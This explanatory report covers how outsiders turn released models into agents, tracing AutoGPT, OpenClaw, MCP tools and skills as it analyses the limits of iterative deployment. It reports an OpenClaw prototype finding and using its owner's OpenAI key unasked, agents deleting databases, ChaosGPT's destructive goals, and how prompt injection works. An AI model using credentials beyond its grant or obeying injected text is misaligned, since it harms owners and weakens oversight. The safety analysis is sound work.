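# AI agents built by outsiders: when third parties give models tools, memory and autonomy that their developers never tested

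## What do outsiders add to a model, and why does it matter for safety?

An AI agent is a program in which an artificial intelligence model works towards a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains, tests and releases the model. Often, someone else then writes the software that gives the model its tools, a memory and permission to carry on without supervision. These builders range from hobbyists to large business-software firms. Anyone who builds on, extends or retrains a model that someone else developed is an outsider, or third party. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025 and found that most ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, whoever had built the rest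 of the agent.

Developers test a model before release, with whatever tools the testers thought to supply, and outsiders add their own tools afterwards. This matters for safety because a developer can have good evidence about a model but very little about what people will have built with it a few months later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, makes a similar point in discussing regulation, arguing that the capabilities and risks of powerful systems increasingly come from the software around the models and the computing power that runs them, as well as from the models themselves.

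A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training has adjusted so that the model responds to text with useful text. Customers of a closed model, such as GPT or Claude, send text to a provider's servers and receive text back. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and alter them. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it instructions, runs its tool calls, stores its memory and controls when it continues. Anthropic warns in *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for programmers, that scaffolds are built on assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. A scaffold written for a less capable model may later run a far more capable one with the same permissions.

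### Capability and affordance

Suppose someone in an ordinary chat window asks a model about an unpaid invoice. The model writes a polite reminder, and the person decides whether to send it. Now suppose the same model runs in a program that has access to the person's inbox, a command line and a timer that prompts the model every hour to deal with anything outstanding. It can send the reminder itself, perhaps to a customer who has already paid. The model's capability, meaning what it has the skill to do once it has the means, is the same in both cases, but its affordances, meaning what its surroundings enable it to do, are very different.

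The open-source agent program OpenClaw has such a timer, called "heartbeat". By default, the program sends the model a standing prompt every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, telling it to read a checklist and follow it. A sample checklist in the documentation includes a quick check of the inbox for anything urgent. The model computes nothing between prompts, so it does not wake itself; a clock in the scaffold starts it. The person running OpenClaw sets the interval, the prompt and the model, and can choose a cheaper model for these unattended runs than for conversation. They can also tell the agent to rewrite its own checklist.

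Apollo Research, a London organisation that works on AI safety, gave the distinction a more exact form in 2023. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, defined affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that are available to a system. They then separated three sets of behaviours. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do under any affordances whatever. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do after using its present affordances to get more. The sets nest:

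contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

In their example, a model such as GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, which puts that task outside its contextual capabilities. With a web browser, it can find an online calculator, so the task becomes reachable even though the model is no better at arithmetic. More affordances enlarge the two inner sets and leave the outer one unchanged. An agent with a command line and an internet connection is hard to test because it can install further tools that nobody can list in advance.

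Capability also differs from propensity, the tendency to behave one way rather than another. A model that could write something harmful but normally refuses has the capability but not the propensity. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *How are AI agents used?* (2026) that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency turns into harm. Stein treats autonomy separately because it depends on how somebody configures the system. The same coding agent can stop for approval before it acts or run through many steps on a single prompt.

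Outsiders can change what a system is able to do, as well as its affordances, meaning what it has access to. Sharkey and colleagues take the whole system as their unit, including the prompts and reference databases around the model, and the text in these can give it new capabilities. A model with no skill at attacking computers may acquire some when its prompt contains the documentation for attack software. A developer therefore can't measure capability once and leave the rest to whoever supplies the tools.

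They mainly recommended auditing any proposed change in affordances, including plugins and scaffolding. They foresaw that users might supply "novel scaffolding" after release, but judged the systems of 2023, in programs such as AutoGPT, too unreliable to make full use of it. Much of that limitation has since disappeared. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that work on their own for hours, days or even weeks. But the audit rule depends on someone proposing the change and an auditor hearing about it, and a hobbyist who connects a model to an inbox doesn't ask anyone for approval.

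### The agent loop

Every agent runs some version of the same cycle, though the details differ between scaffolds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. Codex is a good example because its code is public and Bolin, an OpenAI engineer, explains precisely what each side controls.

1. Instruction. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the local computer and the user's request. OpenAI's server supplies the top-priority system message and fixes the order of the opening parts. The scaffold, on the user's side, supplies the tool list and the instructions, and the user can swap the default instructions for a file of their own.

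2. Model output. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. The model developer has most control here, through training and, where it runs a closed model itself, through its servers. Even so, the user can point Codex at any other server that accepts requests in the same format, and so at a different model.

3. Tool call. The request is structured text and nothing more: the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder. Nothing has happened yet. The scaffold's author writes the rules for which requests run at once and which wait for approval, and the person running the agent chooses among the settings on offer.

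4. Execution. The scaffold runs the command or passes the request to an outside service. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. The sandbox does not cover tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data; those tools must enforce their own limits. Control lies with the tool's author and the person who installed it, and the author's software can change the list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

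5. Result returned. The scaffold appends the output to the prompt and sends the lot back to the model. If the output is a web page or an email, its writer now controls part of the prompt. Prompt injection exploits this: an attacker plants text in such material to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions.

6. Memory written. The scaffold keeps the history of the conversation and sends it again with each new request. When the history grows too long for the model to process, a shorter substitute takes its place. In early versions of Codex the user had to ask for this, and the model wrote a summary; now an OpenAI service produces the substitute automatically, partly in encrypted form, which moves some control back to the provider. OpenClaw also keeps notes in ordinary files that both the user and the agent can edit.

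7. Next step. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message without a tool call. In Codex the user then has the next move. In a scaffold with a timer, the clock may have it.

The developer has the most control at the second step, which produces only text, but the effects on the world come at the fourth step, where an outsider's choices matter most.

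### The chain of parties

Several parties shape what an agent does. The model developer trains the model. An API or cloud provider runs it on its servers and sells access to it, often through an API, an interface that lets other people's programs send requests. The provider is often the developer itself and sometimes a separate cloud company, but an open-weight model on a home computer needs no provider. The scaffold author writes the loop. Tool authors supply the tools the agent can use, and skill authors supply packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. Finally, the person or business that runs the agent connects the accounts and sets the permissions.

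One company can fill several of these roles. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold, and can see how people use the agent. Staufer and colleagues contrast this with a product from HubSpot, a business-software firm, whose customers build their own agents from templates on top of OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party in such chains bears clear responsibility, though they allow that mutual ignorance can also push people towards sturdier designs. Even OpenAI has limited control over the outside tools its agent uses.

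Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness (used here more narrowly to mean the instructions and guardrails), the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. In Anthropic's example, Claude can read an expense receipt without tools but cannot file it. The company observes that most policy discussion centres on the model, although an agent's behaviour depends on all four components, and that a permissive tool or an exposed environment can undo the benefits of good training. Anthropic sells models and has an obvious interest in sharing responsibility with others. But Bolin's account of where the Codex sandbox ends, which was only meant to explain how the software works, supports the same conclusion.

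### Releasing AI step by step

Iterative deployment means releasing AI in steps, watching for failures and correcting them before the next step. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, makes the case for this clearly. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. That would make it cautious to treat today's systems as more dangerous than they look, which is the reason the company gives for initially withholding its early language model GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of ever more useful systems. In that case, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the present one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". By releasing a system, the developer learns about real misuse, gives "society time to adapt" and lets people enjoy the benefits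 meanwhile.

OpenAI qualifies this, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems", and says it may restrict a risky model to trusted users or a constrained setting. It also says that a company should consider how a malicious party could modify a model's weights before sharing them, and that people must remain able to shut down systems that run on personal devices. It suggests remote monitoring and fail-safes for those systems, but doesn't explain who would put them into somebody else's software.

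Fortune (2025) reported a different complaint from Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research. In his view, the document makes the company favour release unless somebody has indisputable proof of immediate danger. If he is right, catching failures after release matters even more.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that its earlier tests missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still follows the same stages, from research to internal use to public release. The method worked in the case reported in July, where one company controlled the model, the monitoring and the ability to shut the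 model off.

OpenAI does not state what must be true for the method to work, so the four conditions below are inferred from its descriptions.

1. Each step is small compared with what the developer has tested. An outsider who gives last year's model an inbox, a command line and a timer takes a large step, and there is no new model whose release would prompt a test. In Apollo's terms, the absolute capabilities may stay where they were while the reachable ones jump.

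2. Someone who can act sees the failures. The provider of a closed model sees the text that passes through its servers but not everything the agent's actions did elsewhere, and OpenAI lets some customers opt out of having it store their data at all. The person running the agent may see the damage but cannot retrain a closed model, and when people run a downloaded model on their own machines its developer sees nothing.

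3. The correction reaches systems in use before the next step. A developer can replace a closed model on its own servers, but it cannot rewrite an outsider's scaffold or recall a downloaded copy. Nor do outsiders have to wait for the correction before they add the next feature.

4. Early failures are recoverable. This condition carries the most weight, because people can live with a large step or a slow correction only as long as they can undo the damage. Rolling back a model does not bring back what an agent has destroyed or make private again what it has exposed, and Stein cites agents that deleted live databases and laid open hundreds of thousands of patient records. Whether a mistake is reversible depends largely on the tools, and outsiders choose many of those.

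## How soon after a model's release do outsiders turn it into an agent?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and sixteen days later a programmer outside the company published AutoGPT, a free program that ran the model as an agent. A developer that plans to release a model, watch for failures and correct them has to work within intervals this short. It can take much longer for many people to start using such an agent. Developers also sometimes build their own versions of what outsiders made first, and outsiders sometimes copy agents that companies sell. The table lists the delays for these four events separately.

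| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model release to first outside agent | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | AutoGPT, 30 March 2023 | 16 days |
| Model release to first outside agent | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | OpenClaw's first public code, 24 November 2025 | None: the code probably came a few hours before the model |
| First agent to mass use | OpenClaw's first public code, 24 November 2025 | More than 100,000 GitHub stars, by 30 January 2026 | 67 days |
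| Outside tool to developer's own version | Unofficial Google Calendar tool, 5 December 2024 | Built-in tool in Claude, April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Outside tool to developer's own version | Unofficial Google Calendar tool, 5 December 2024 | Built-in tool in ChatGPT, August 2025 | About 8 months |
| Company's product to outside copy | OpenAI's Deep Research, 2 February 2025 | Hugging Face's open version, 4 February 2025 | 2 days |
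| Company's product to outside copy | Manus, 6 March 2025 | OpenManus, March 2025 | About 1 day |
| Company's product to outside copy | DeepSeek Harness, August 2026 | DeepSeek published the code itself | None |

### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, wrote AutoGPT. The user gave the agent a name, a role and a main objective, with up to five sub-goals. The program had the model split the objective into smaller tasks, gave it a web browser and a place to store files, and fed each result back to the model without waiting for the user. AutoGPT soon topped the list of trending projects on GitHub, where most open-source programmers publish their code. People tried using it to research markets, outline podcasts and write software.

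Someone also used AutoGPT to create ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos, control people through manipulation and attain immortality. The press was covering it by 10 April, eleven days after AutoGPT's release. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted contemptuous tweets about humans. Its maker needed nobody's permission to set those goals, so the fact that it did little harm is better evidence of what agents could do in 2023 than of anyone's control over them.

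AutoGPT did little better with more ordinary goals. It often lost track of what it had already done and repeatedly attempted the same subtask. Because it used its own output as feedback, one invented fact could make every later step wrong. When a Wired reporter asked it for a public figure's email address, it didn't find the right one.

Failure was also expensive. OpenAI charged at least 3 cents for every 1,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words, sent to GPT-4. The scaffold had to resend the accumulated text at every step. A step that sent 8,000 tokens, roughly the most the standard GPT-4 could take in, cost 24 cents for the input alone. Fifty such steps cost $12, even if the agent made no progress.

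### How OpenClaw began

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, spent 13 years building a company that made software for displaying PDF files, then sold it. He says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that he had wanted an AI personal assistant since April 2025. He loaded his WhatsApp messages into GPT-4.1 and asked it questions about his friendships, and the answers moved his friends to tears. He dropped the idea because he assumed that all the big AI companies would build such an assistant, but by November none had built one that satisfied him.

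Steinberger built his prototype in an hour. It passed a WhatsApp message to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and sent back the reply. He spent a few more hours adding images, then used it on a trip to Marrakesh to translate things and find restaurants. Nearly all of its ability came from a model and a scaffold that Anthropic had already released. For most of 2025 they lacked only someone to connect them to a chat app, partly because Steinberger was waiting for the developers to do it.

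OpenClaw probably did not begin as a response to Claude Opus 4.5, although both appeared on 24 November 2025 and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the model as the best in the world for coding, agents and computer use. The programmer Willison (2026) extracted every version of the project's title from its Git history, the dated record of changes to the code. The earliest is timestamped 11:23 Central European Time, which was 2:23 a.m. in California. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025), written that day, says Anthropic released the model "this morning", and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new flagship Claude Opus 4.5 model* (2025) is timestamped 14:00 on the American east coast. Unless Anthropic launched the model in the middle of the Californian night, Steinberger's code came first, and his prototype was older still.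 The new model was, however, available during the two months in which the project grew.

The starting date also depends on what counts as an agent. Steinberger first called the project Warelay and described it as a WhatsApp relay. On 3 December he renamed it CLAWDIS, a "gateway for AI agents", and on 19 December he began describing it as a personal AI assistant. If only the personal assistant counts as an agent, the starting date is 25 days after the time stamp. The project became Clawdbot in early January. Anthropic's lawyers objected to the resemblance to "Claude", so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later.

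### What OpenClaw adds to a model

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs on the user's own computer or a rented server. It holds the user's passwords and keys, connects to the chat services and calls whichever model the user has chosen. It gives that model four things that a plain chat window lacks.

- **Memory that lasts between conversations.** A searchable index covers the agent's note files, and a background process, which the project calls dreaming, periodically consolidates them. Current versions label each piece of memory with its origin, so that text from a web page does not later pass for the owner's own words.
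- **Messaging channels.** The owner talks to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack and other services. Other people can send messages to the same accounts. By default, current versions answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and keep the message from the agent.
- **Scheduled runs.** Besides the heartbeat timer, users can set jobs for particular times. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes many users installing the program on Mac mini computers that they leave on day and night.
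- **Shell access.** The agent can run commands on the computer, which lets it use any program already there, install others and change OpenClaw itself. Steinberger deliberately told the agent where to find its own source code and documentation, and users who disliked something could ask the agent to rewrite it.

Shell access matters most, because it lets the agent go beyond what the builder planned. In Marrakesh, Steinberger absent-mindedly sent his prototype a voice message, and it answered even though he had built support only for text and images. When he asked how, the agent explained that it had received a file without an extension, inspected the first bytes to identify the audio format and converted the file with a program on his machine. It lacked the usual transcription software, so it found his OpenAI key, which nobody had told it to use, and sent the recording to OpenAI. This is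 Steinberger's retelling of the agent's explanation, but a coding agent can easily do each step. In Apollo Research's terms, transcription was a reachable capability, and Steinberger learned about it only after the agent had used it.

Steinberger then connected the agent to a public Discord server so that others could watch it work. He had not yet built a sandbox, and the only protection was a prompt telling the agent to listen to him alone. The project has since added many security features, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, sandboxing is still off by default and commands run on the host machine without asking for approval. The reason given is that the standard installation is an assistant for "one trusted operator". Businesses that want tighter limits have to switch them on. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made installation faster and easier but left sandboxing off by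 default.

### Why AutoGPT disappointed and OpenClaw was useful

The two programs gave a model many of the same affordances. In the spring of 2023, AutoGPT already let a model run in a loop, use the internet and files, and act without constant approval. Over the next two and a half years, models' ability to use these affordances changed far more than the affordances themselves.

In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) dates the change to November 2025, when coding agents went "from often-work to mostly-work". He attributes this to OpenAI and Anthropic spending a year training their models on programming tasks whose results a computer could check, especially for use in the companies' own scaffolds. In January, Willison (2026) had described the same change as incremental improvement tipping models across an "invisible capability line".

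Some arithmetic shows how a gradual improvement can feel like a line. Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 8% of 50-step tasks. At 99%, it finishes about 61%. That gain of four percentage points per step is the difference between a toy and an agent people will leave running overnight. Real agents can notice a mistake and try another way, so this calculation underestimates how often they succeed, but recovering from mistakes is itself a skill, and AutoGPT clearly lacked it.

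Opus 4.5 also accepts 200,000 tokens at a time, about 25 times as many as the standard GPT-4, so an agent can work much longer before its earlier work no longer fits. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens, so the 8,000-token step that cost 24 cents with GPT-4 cost 4 cents with Opus 4.5.

The model may not explain the whole difference, because OpenClaw was also better designed for everyday use. People could reach it through WhatsApp, which they already had open, and Steinberger had spent months writing small command-line tools that his agent could use. He argues on the Lex Fridman Podcast that rearranging existing parts and adding a few new ideas can be "all the magic that you need". Nobody seems to have run the clean experiment, which would put a late-2025 model in the original AutoGPT and GPT-4 in OpenClaw. The closest test is a reviewer's from 2023, in which AutoGPT wrote a more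 thorough report on laptops with GPT-4 than with the weaker GPT-3.5. The voice message also suggests that the model was the main cause, because in that case the scaffold contributed only shell access.

If model capability was the main limit, the fact that an affordance seems harmless with today's model is weak evidence that it will be harmless with next year's. Testers who watched AutoGPT repeat steps without making progress in 2023 could reasonably have called it safe. AutoGPT's loop has hardly changed since then, and anyone can still download it.

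### From weekend project to foundation

Steinberger says OpenClaw gained real momentum on 1 January 2026, when people watching on Discord began making videos about it. He worked with four to ten coding agents at once and recorded about 6,600 changes to the code that month. By 30 January, OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub and had drawn two million visitors in a single week, according to its naming announcement. Two weeks later, Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars and 600 contributors. Much of the publicity came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January.

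A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, so star counts measure attention better than use. Other signs do suggest heavy use. Willison reports that Mac minis began selling out around Silicon Valley because people were buying them to run their agents. By mid-2026, OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new "claws" a week, but this is a promotional figure, the project doesn't explain how it counts claws, and one person can start several.

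The users were also no longer the people Steinberger had built it for. One of the project's maintainers warned on Discord that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who didn't understand how to run a command line.

OpenClaw's success was costing Steinberger up to $10,000 a month in server bills, according to Fortune (2026), and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had approached him personally. On 15 February he announced that he would join OpenAI. On his blog, steipete, he explained that he wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", which would need more thought about safety, as well as access to the newest models and research. OpenClaw would pass to a foundation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would keep supporting it as an open-source project, Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026).

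Volunteers still ran OpenClaw for some time afterwards. The Information reported that they were struggling to keep up and were unsure whether to turn an experimental hacker project into something companies could rely on. The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit with full-time staff. The University of Michigan is its largest donor, and OpenAI is another major donor. Its partners include Nvidia, Tencent and Microsoft, which has built an always-on business agent, Scout, on OpenClaw's code. The foundation wants the project to be "the Switzerland of AI", open to every model and company.

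Steinberger still makes the decisions about OpenClaw, especially the technical ones, while leading a team at OpenAI, which makes the distinction between outsider and developer less clear. For Anthropic or DeepSeek, OpenClaw is still someone else's scaffold around their models, but one of their largest competitors now employs the person who directs it. OpenAI has more influence over OpenClaw than any developer had over AutoGPT, but it cannot recall the program because the licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code.

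### Copying in both directions

OpenAI hired OpenClaw's author 83 days after the tool's first code became public. Model developers usually respond to an outside tool by building their own instead. The example with the clearest dates is an unofficial tool that connected agents to Google Calendar, which somebody published on GitHub on 5 December 2024, ten days after Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol. Stein compares it with the built-in calendar tools, which reached Claude in April 2025 and ChatGPT in August. People willing to install the unofficial tool could therefore connect agents to their calendars four to eight months before the companies offered this to everyone.

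Stein infers from this that public tools can show early what the wider population will later do with agents. During the same interval, a developer that tests only its own product will miss the tools outsiders have already built. For example, a test of Claude's built-in features in January 2025 would not have covered a calendar tool, although Claude users could already connect one. The developer's later version may well be safer, but it isn't available during those months.

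Outsiders copy finished products much faster. OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025. Two days later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published an open imitation that its team had given itself 24 hours to build. On GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and several steps of reasoning, the imitation scored about 55%, against about 67% for OpenAI's agent. The team got its best results with o1, a closed OpenAI model accessed through the ordinary API. It copied the scaffold but not the special training that OpenAI had given the model inside Deep Research, and the lack of that training probably explains part of the gap.

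Manus, a general-purpose agent from a Chinese start-up, appeared on 6 March 2025 and ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. Programmers connected with MetaGPT, an open-source agent project, released OpenManus within about a day and said they had built the first version in three hours. Such a quick prototype may not match the original, but a public demonstration shows which parts to combine. A company that holds back an agent until it has added safeguards therefore can't assume that outsiders will take long to copy the basic design once they have seen it work.

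In the second half of 2026, some developers released their own scaffolds, so outsiders no longer had to copy them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, released its agent scaffold as open-source software in August, according to InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door to Modular, Unbundled AI* (2026). The scaffold has a small core that accepts plugins from other people, and it keeps a permanent log of the agent's actions. OpenAI had already published the code for its Codex command-line program, and according to OpenClaw's documentation it opened the full harness in the same month. OpenClaw can now run Codex's own loop as a plugin while keeping control of the chat channels, memory and permissions. An outsider can start with the scaffold in which the developer trained the model, then add an inbox and a timer.

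### Which projects get dates

All these cases come from projects that became famous, which distorts each delay differently. AutoGPT was the first well-known agent built on GPT-4, but a forgotten program may have come earlier, so sixteen days is an upper limit on how long outsiders took to build the first one.

Estimates of the delay before mass use err in the opposite direction, because they leave out projects that never spread. OpenClaw took 67 days to collect its first 100,000 stars, but most agents on GitHub never reach that number and so have no delay to record. Fortune counts OpenClaw as Steinberger's 44th project, and an average over all 44 would be very different from 67 days. The calendar comparison likewise includes only a tool that developers chose to build for themselves, and the copies of Deep Research and Manus drew attention because they were built so quickly.

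A fairer measurement would list every important model released in some period and find the earliest outside agent for each, including agents that nobody noticed. It would also record the products that nobody copied and the tools that no developer adopted. Stein's collection of public tools partly does this, since it includes obscure ones, but it tracks tools rather than whole agents. Until somebody does the full measurement, the cases can establish that delays of days are possible, but not how common they are.

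Even a complete list would not show that outsiders no longer have to build a new agent for each model. In March 2023 someone had to write AutoGPT before GPT-4 could run in it, whereas OpenClaw's users only have to change a setting to switch models. OpenClaw's release of 30 January 2026 added support for two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash, and existing users could give either one access to their notes, chat accounts and shell. Unless its provider prevents it, a new model can now run in thousands of existing agents on the day it comes out.

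## How did shared tools and skills widen what agents can do?

OpenClaw's users can switch models by changing a setting, and since November 2024 people have been able to add tools to an agent almost as easily. Before then, a programmer who wanted an agent to search a database usually had to write a connector for that agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gave programmers a common format, and by February 2026 they had published at least 177,000 tools in it. Skills appeared in late 2025 and spread even faster.

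### How an agent uses a tool it has never seen

An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to agents, from the user's own computer or over the internet. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when someone connects one.

For example, a server might search a company's support tickets. The agent's software connects to the server, and the two settle on a version of the protocol. The software then sends a tools/list request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description of what it does and the values it needs, such as the words to search for. The software merges this list with those from any other servers and shows the result to the model. The usual agent loop follows. When the user asks for a summary of this week's complaints, the model requests the search tool, the software forwards the request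 as tools/call, and the server returns the results.

The model needs no training on the ticket server, because it chooses the tool by reading the tool's description. Any model that can follow a description and write a correctly structured request can use the tool, including models released long after the tool's author has stopped working on it. MCP also reduces the number of connectors needed. Linking 10 agent programs to 100 services would take 1,000 connectors if each pairing needed its own, but with MCP it takes 110, one for each program and one for each service.

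The saving also creates a safety problem. Someone who writes a connector for one agent knows both the agent and the service it will connect to, but the author of an MCP server doesn't know which models will call it or what other tools they will have. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now looks after the protocol, reports that Paul Carleton, an MCP maintainer at Anthropic, has described a related problem. Online services traditionally registered each outside application before giving it access, but MCP connects programs that have had no earlier contact with each other.

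Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A tool that reads web pages exposes the agent to prompt injection, and a tool that sends email gives it a way to do what the attacker wants. Each author could test their own tool thoroughly and find nothing wrong. Stein, whose collection of public tools supplied the calendar example, counted 19,388 servers, which make about 188 million possible pairs, far more than anyone will test. That number exaggerates the problem somewhat, since Guo and colleagues found that 81% of the 341 agent-side programs they examined could connect to only one server. But Codex and OpenClaw already come with a command line, so even the first server a user adds creates a new combination.

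### From reading to acting

There is little public data on what agents do, so Stein studied the tools people build for them. Stein found 73,338 candidate servers on GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. After removing duplicates and projects with no stars, Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that each remaining entry was a working server with clearly defined tools, rather than documentation or unrelated code. The 19,388 servers that passed offered 177,436 tools and dated from November 2024 to February 2026.

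Claude also sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, for instance by searching the web. Reasoning tools analyse it. Action tools change something outside the model, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and agreed with Claude 81% of the time.

Of the published tools, 51% only read data and 36% take actions. Stein found monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers on NPM and PyPI, the public libraries from which programmers usually install JavaScript and Python packages. Weighted by downloads, the share of tools that take actions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

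Servers from registered companies, such as Microsoft's Playwright for controlling browsers, accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. The share of action tools among these servers rose even further, from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists were not the main cause of the increase.

Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Finance was the main exception among high-stakes occupations, with more action tools than the general pattern would predict, including tools for making payments. In medicine, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions.

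The 65% figure is only a rough measure of use, because it is based on downloads and Stein could not see whether any agent then called the tools. Stein also counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose 100 people install a browser server with 20 tools for clicking and typing and 5 for reading, and another 100 install a search server with 2 reading tools. Action tools would then make up 74% of "use", although half the people only wanted to search. The figure would also rise if a company split one browser action tool into ten, even if agents could do nothing new.

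The direction is probably still right. Stein classified whole servers as general-purpose if they reach open-ended environments such as the web, and their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. Nearly all of those downloads included ways to act. This rise is smaller than the one from 27% to 65%, and may be a better guide to how quickly agents' work has changed.

The collection doesn't include private tools. Companies write connectors for their own systems without publishing them, and the connectors built into chat products aren't distributed through NPM or PyPI. The collection therefore shows only the minimum that agents can reach. The number of public tools is also a poor measure of reach, because a single tool that operates a browser can use almost any website a person can, which may expand what an agent can do more than thousands of narrow connectors would.

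### How much of the growth is real?

To find out whether the MCP markets were growing or just filling up with junk, Guo and colleagues spent 14 days in 2025 collecting 17,630 listings from six of them. More than half were invalid, including placeholders, copies and abandoned prototypes. That left 8,401 valid projects, of which 8,060 were servers and 341 were agent-side programs. On one site, MCP Market, only 26% of the listed servers were valid. A market's own total is probably two to four times the number of usable tools.

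It would be a mistake to halve Stein's total for the same reason, because Stein had already thrown out almost three-quarters of the candidates. The finding on maintenance is more useful here. Guo and colleagues report that programmers had updated 40.9% of the valid servers within the previous 90 days. (They also report that 21.9% had been inactive for over a year, which is hard to believen of a protocol that was itself barely a year old.)

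Stein's count of published tools grew from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, or 36-fold. The count is a running total, so it includes tools their authors have abandoned. But even if people were maintaining all of the tools counted in January 2025 and only 41% of those counted in February 2026, the number of maintained tools would have grown from 4,888 to about 72,600, or 15-fold. This estimate is rough because the 41% comes from a different sample and some finished tools need no updates, but abandoned projects can't explain most of the growth.

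Monthly downloads grew far more over the same period, from about 80,000 to 14 million. Junk entries distort this count less, since few people install a placeholder. But a coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine may download the same server every time, so one busy user can look like hundreds. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. Later totals are bigger and no easier to interpret. McDaniel's *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026*, a report from an industry conference that October, quotes MCP's lead maintainer as counting 4.17 billion downloads since the protocol began.

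The supply of working tools probably grew more than tenfold in about a year. Their use probably grew too, by an unknown amount, mostly in programming and through a fairly small number of popular servers. The abandoned servers add little to what agents do in practice, but they are still a security problem because anyone can install one and nobody is fixing its flaws.

### Tools that agents help to write

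Agents now help build some of the tools that agents use. Stein searched the first month of each project's history for signs of AI help, such as a line crediting a coding agent as co-author, a settings file for such an agent or a change submitted from a bot's account. The share of new servers with at least one sign rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude accounted for 69% of the servers with AI help.

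This method misses people who asked a chatbot for code and pasted it in, since they left no label. They were probably more common in early 2025, when fewer programmers used coding agents, so the true rise may have been less steep. A co-author line also doesn't mean that an agent thought of the tool or published it alone. But the figures suggest that writing a tool now takes much less of the human effort that used to limit how fast outsiders could extend a model.

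An agent that can write a tool whenever it needs one has no reason to publish it. Stein acknowledges that if agents routinely write their own tools, counting public tools will no longer work as a way to monitor them. OpenClaw is already partly capable of this, because it can install programs and change its own code.

### Skills

An agent uses tools to take actions, and it can follow skills that explain how to do particular tasks. A skill is a folder containing a file of plain instructions, named SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts and reference material. One for code review might have the agent read every file in a project, run a particular script on each and write up the findings under set headings. Anthropic developed the format because the general knowledge of its coding agent, Claude Code, was broad but often didn't cover the procedures that businesses follow.

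The agent loads a skill in stages. At first the scaffold shows the model only the skill's name and a short description. If the task seems to match, the model reads the full instructions, and it runs any scripts only when it needs them. A user can therefore install thousands of skills without filling the model's prompt, but someone who inspects the prompt at the start of a run sees very little of what the agent might later be told to do.

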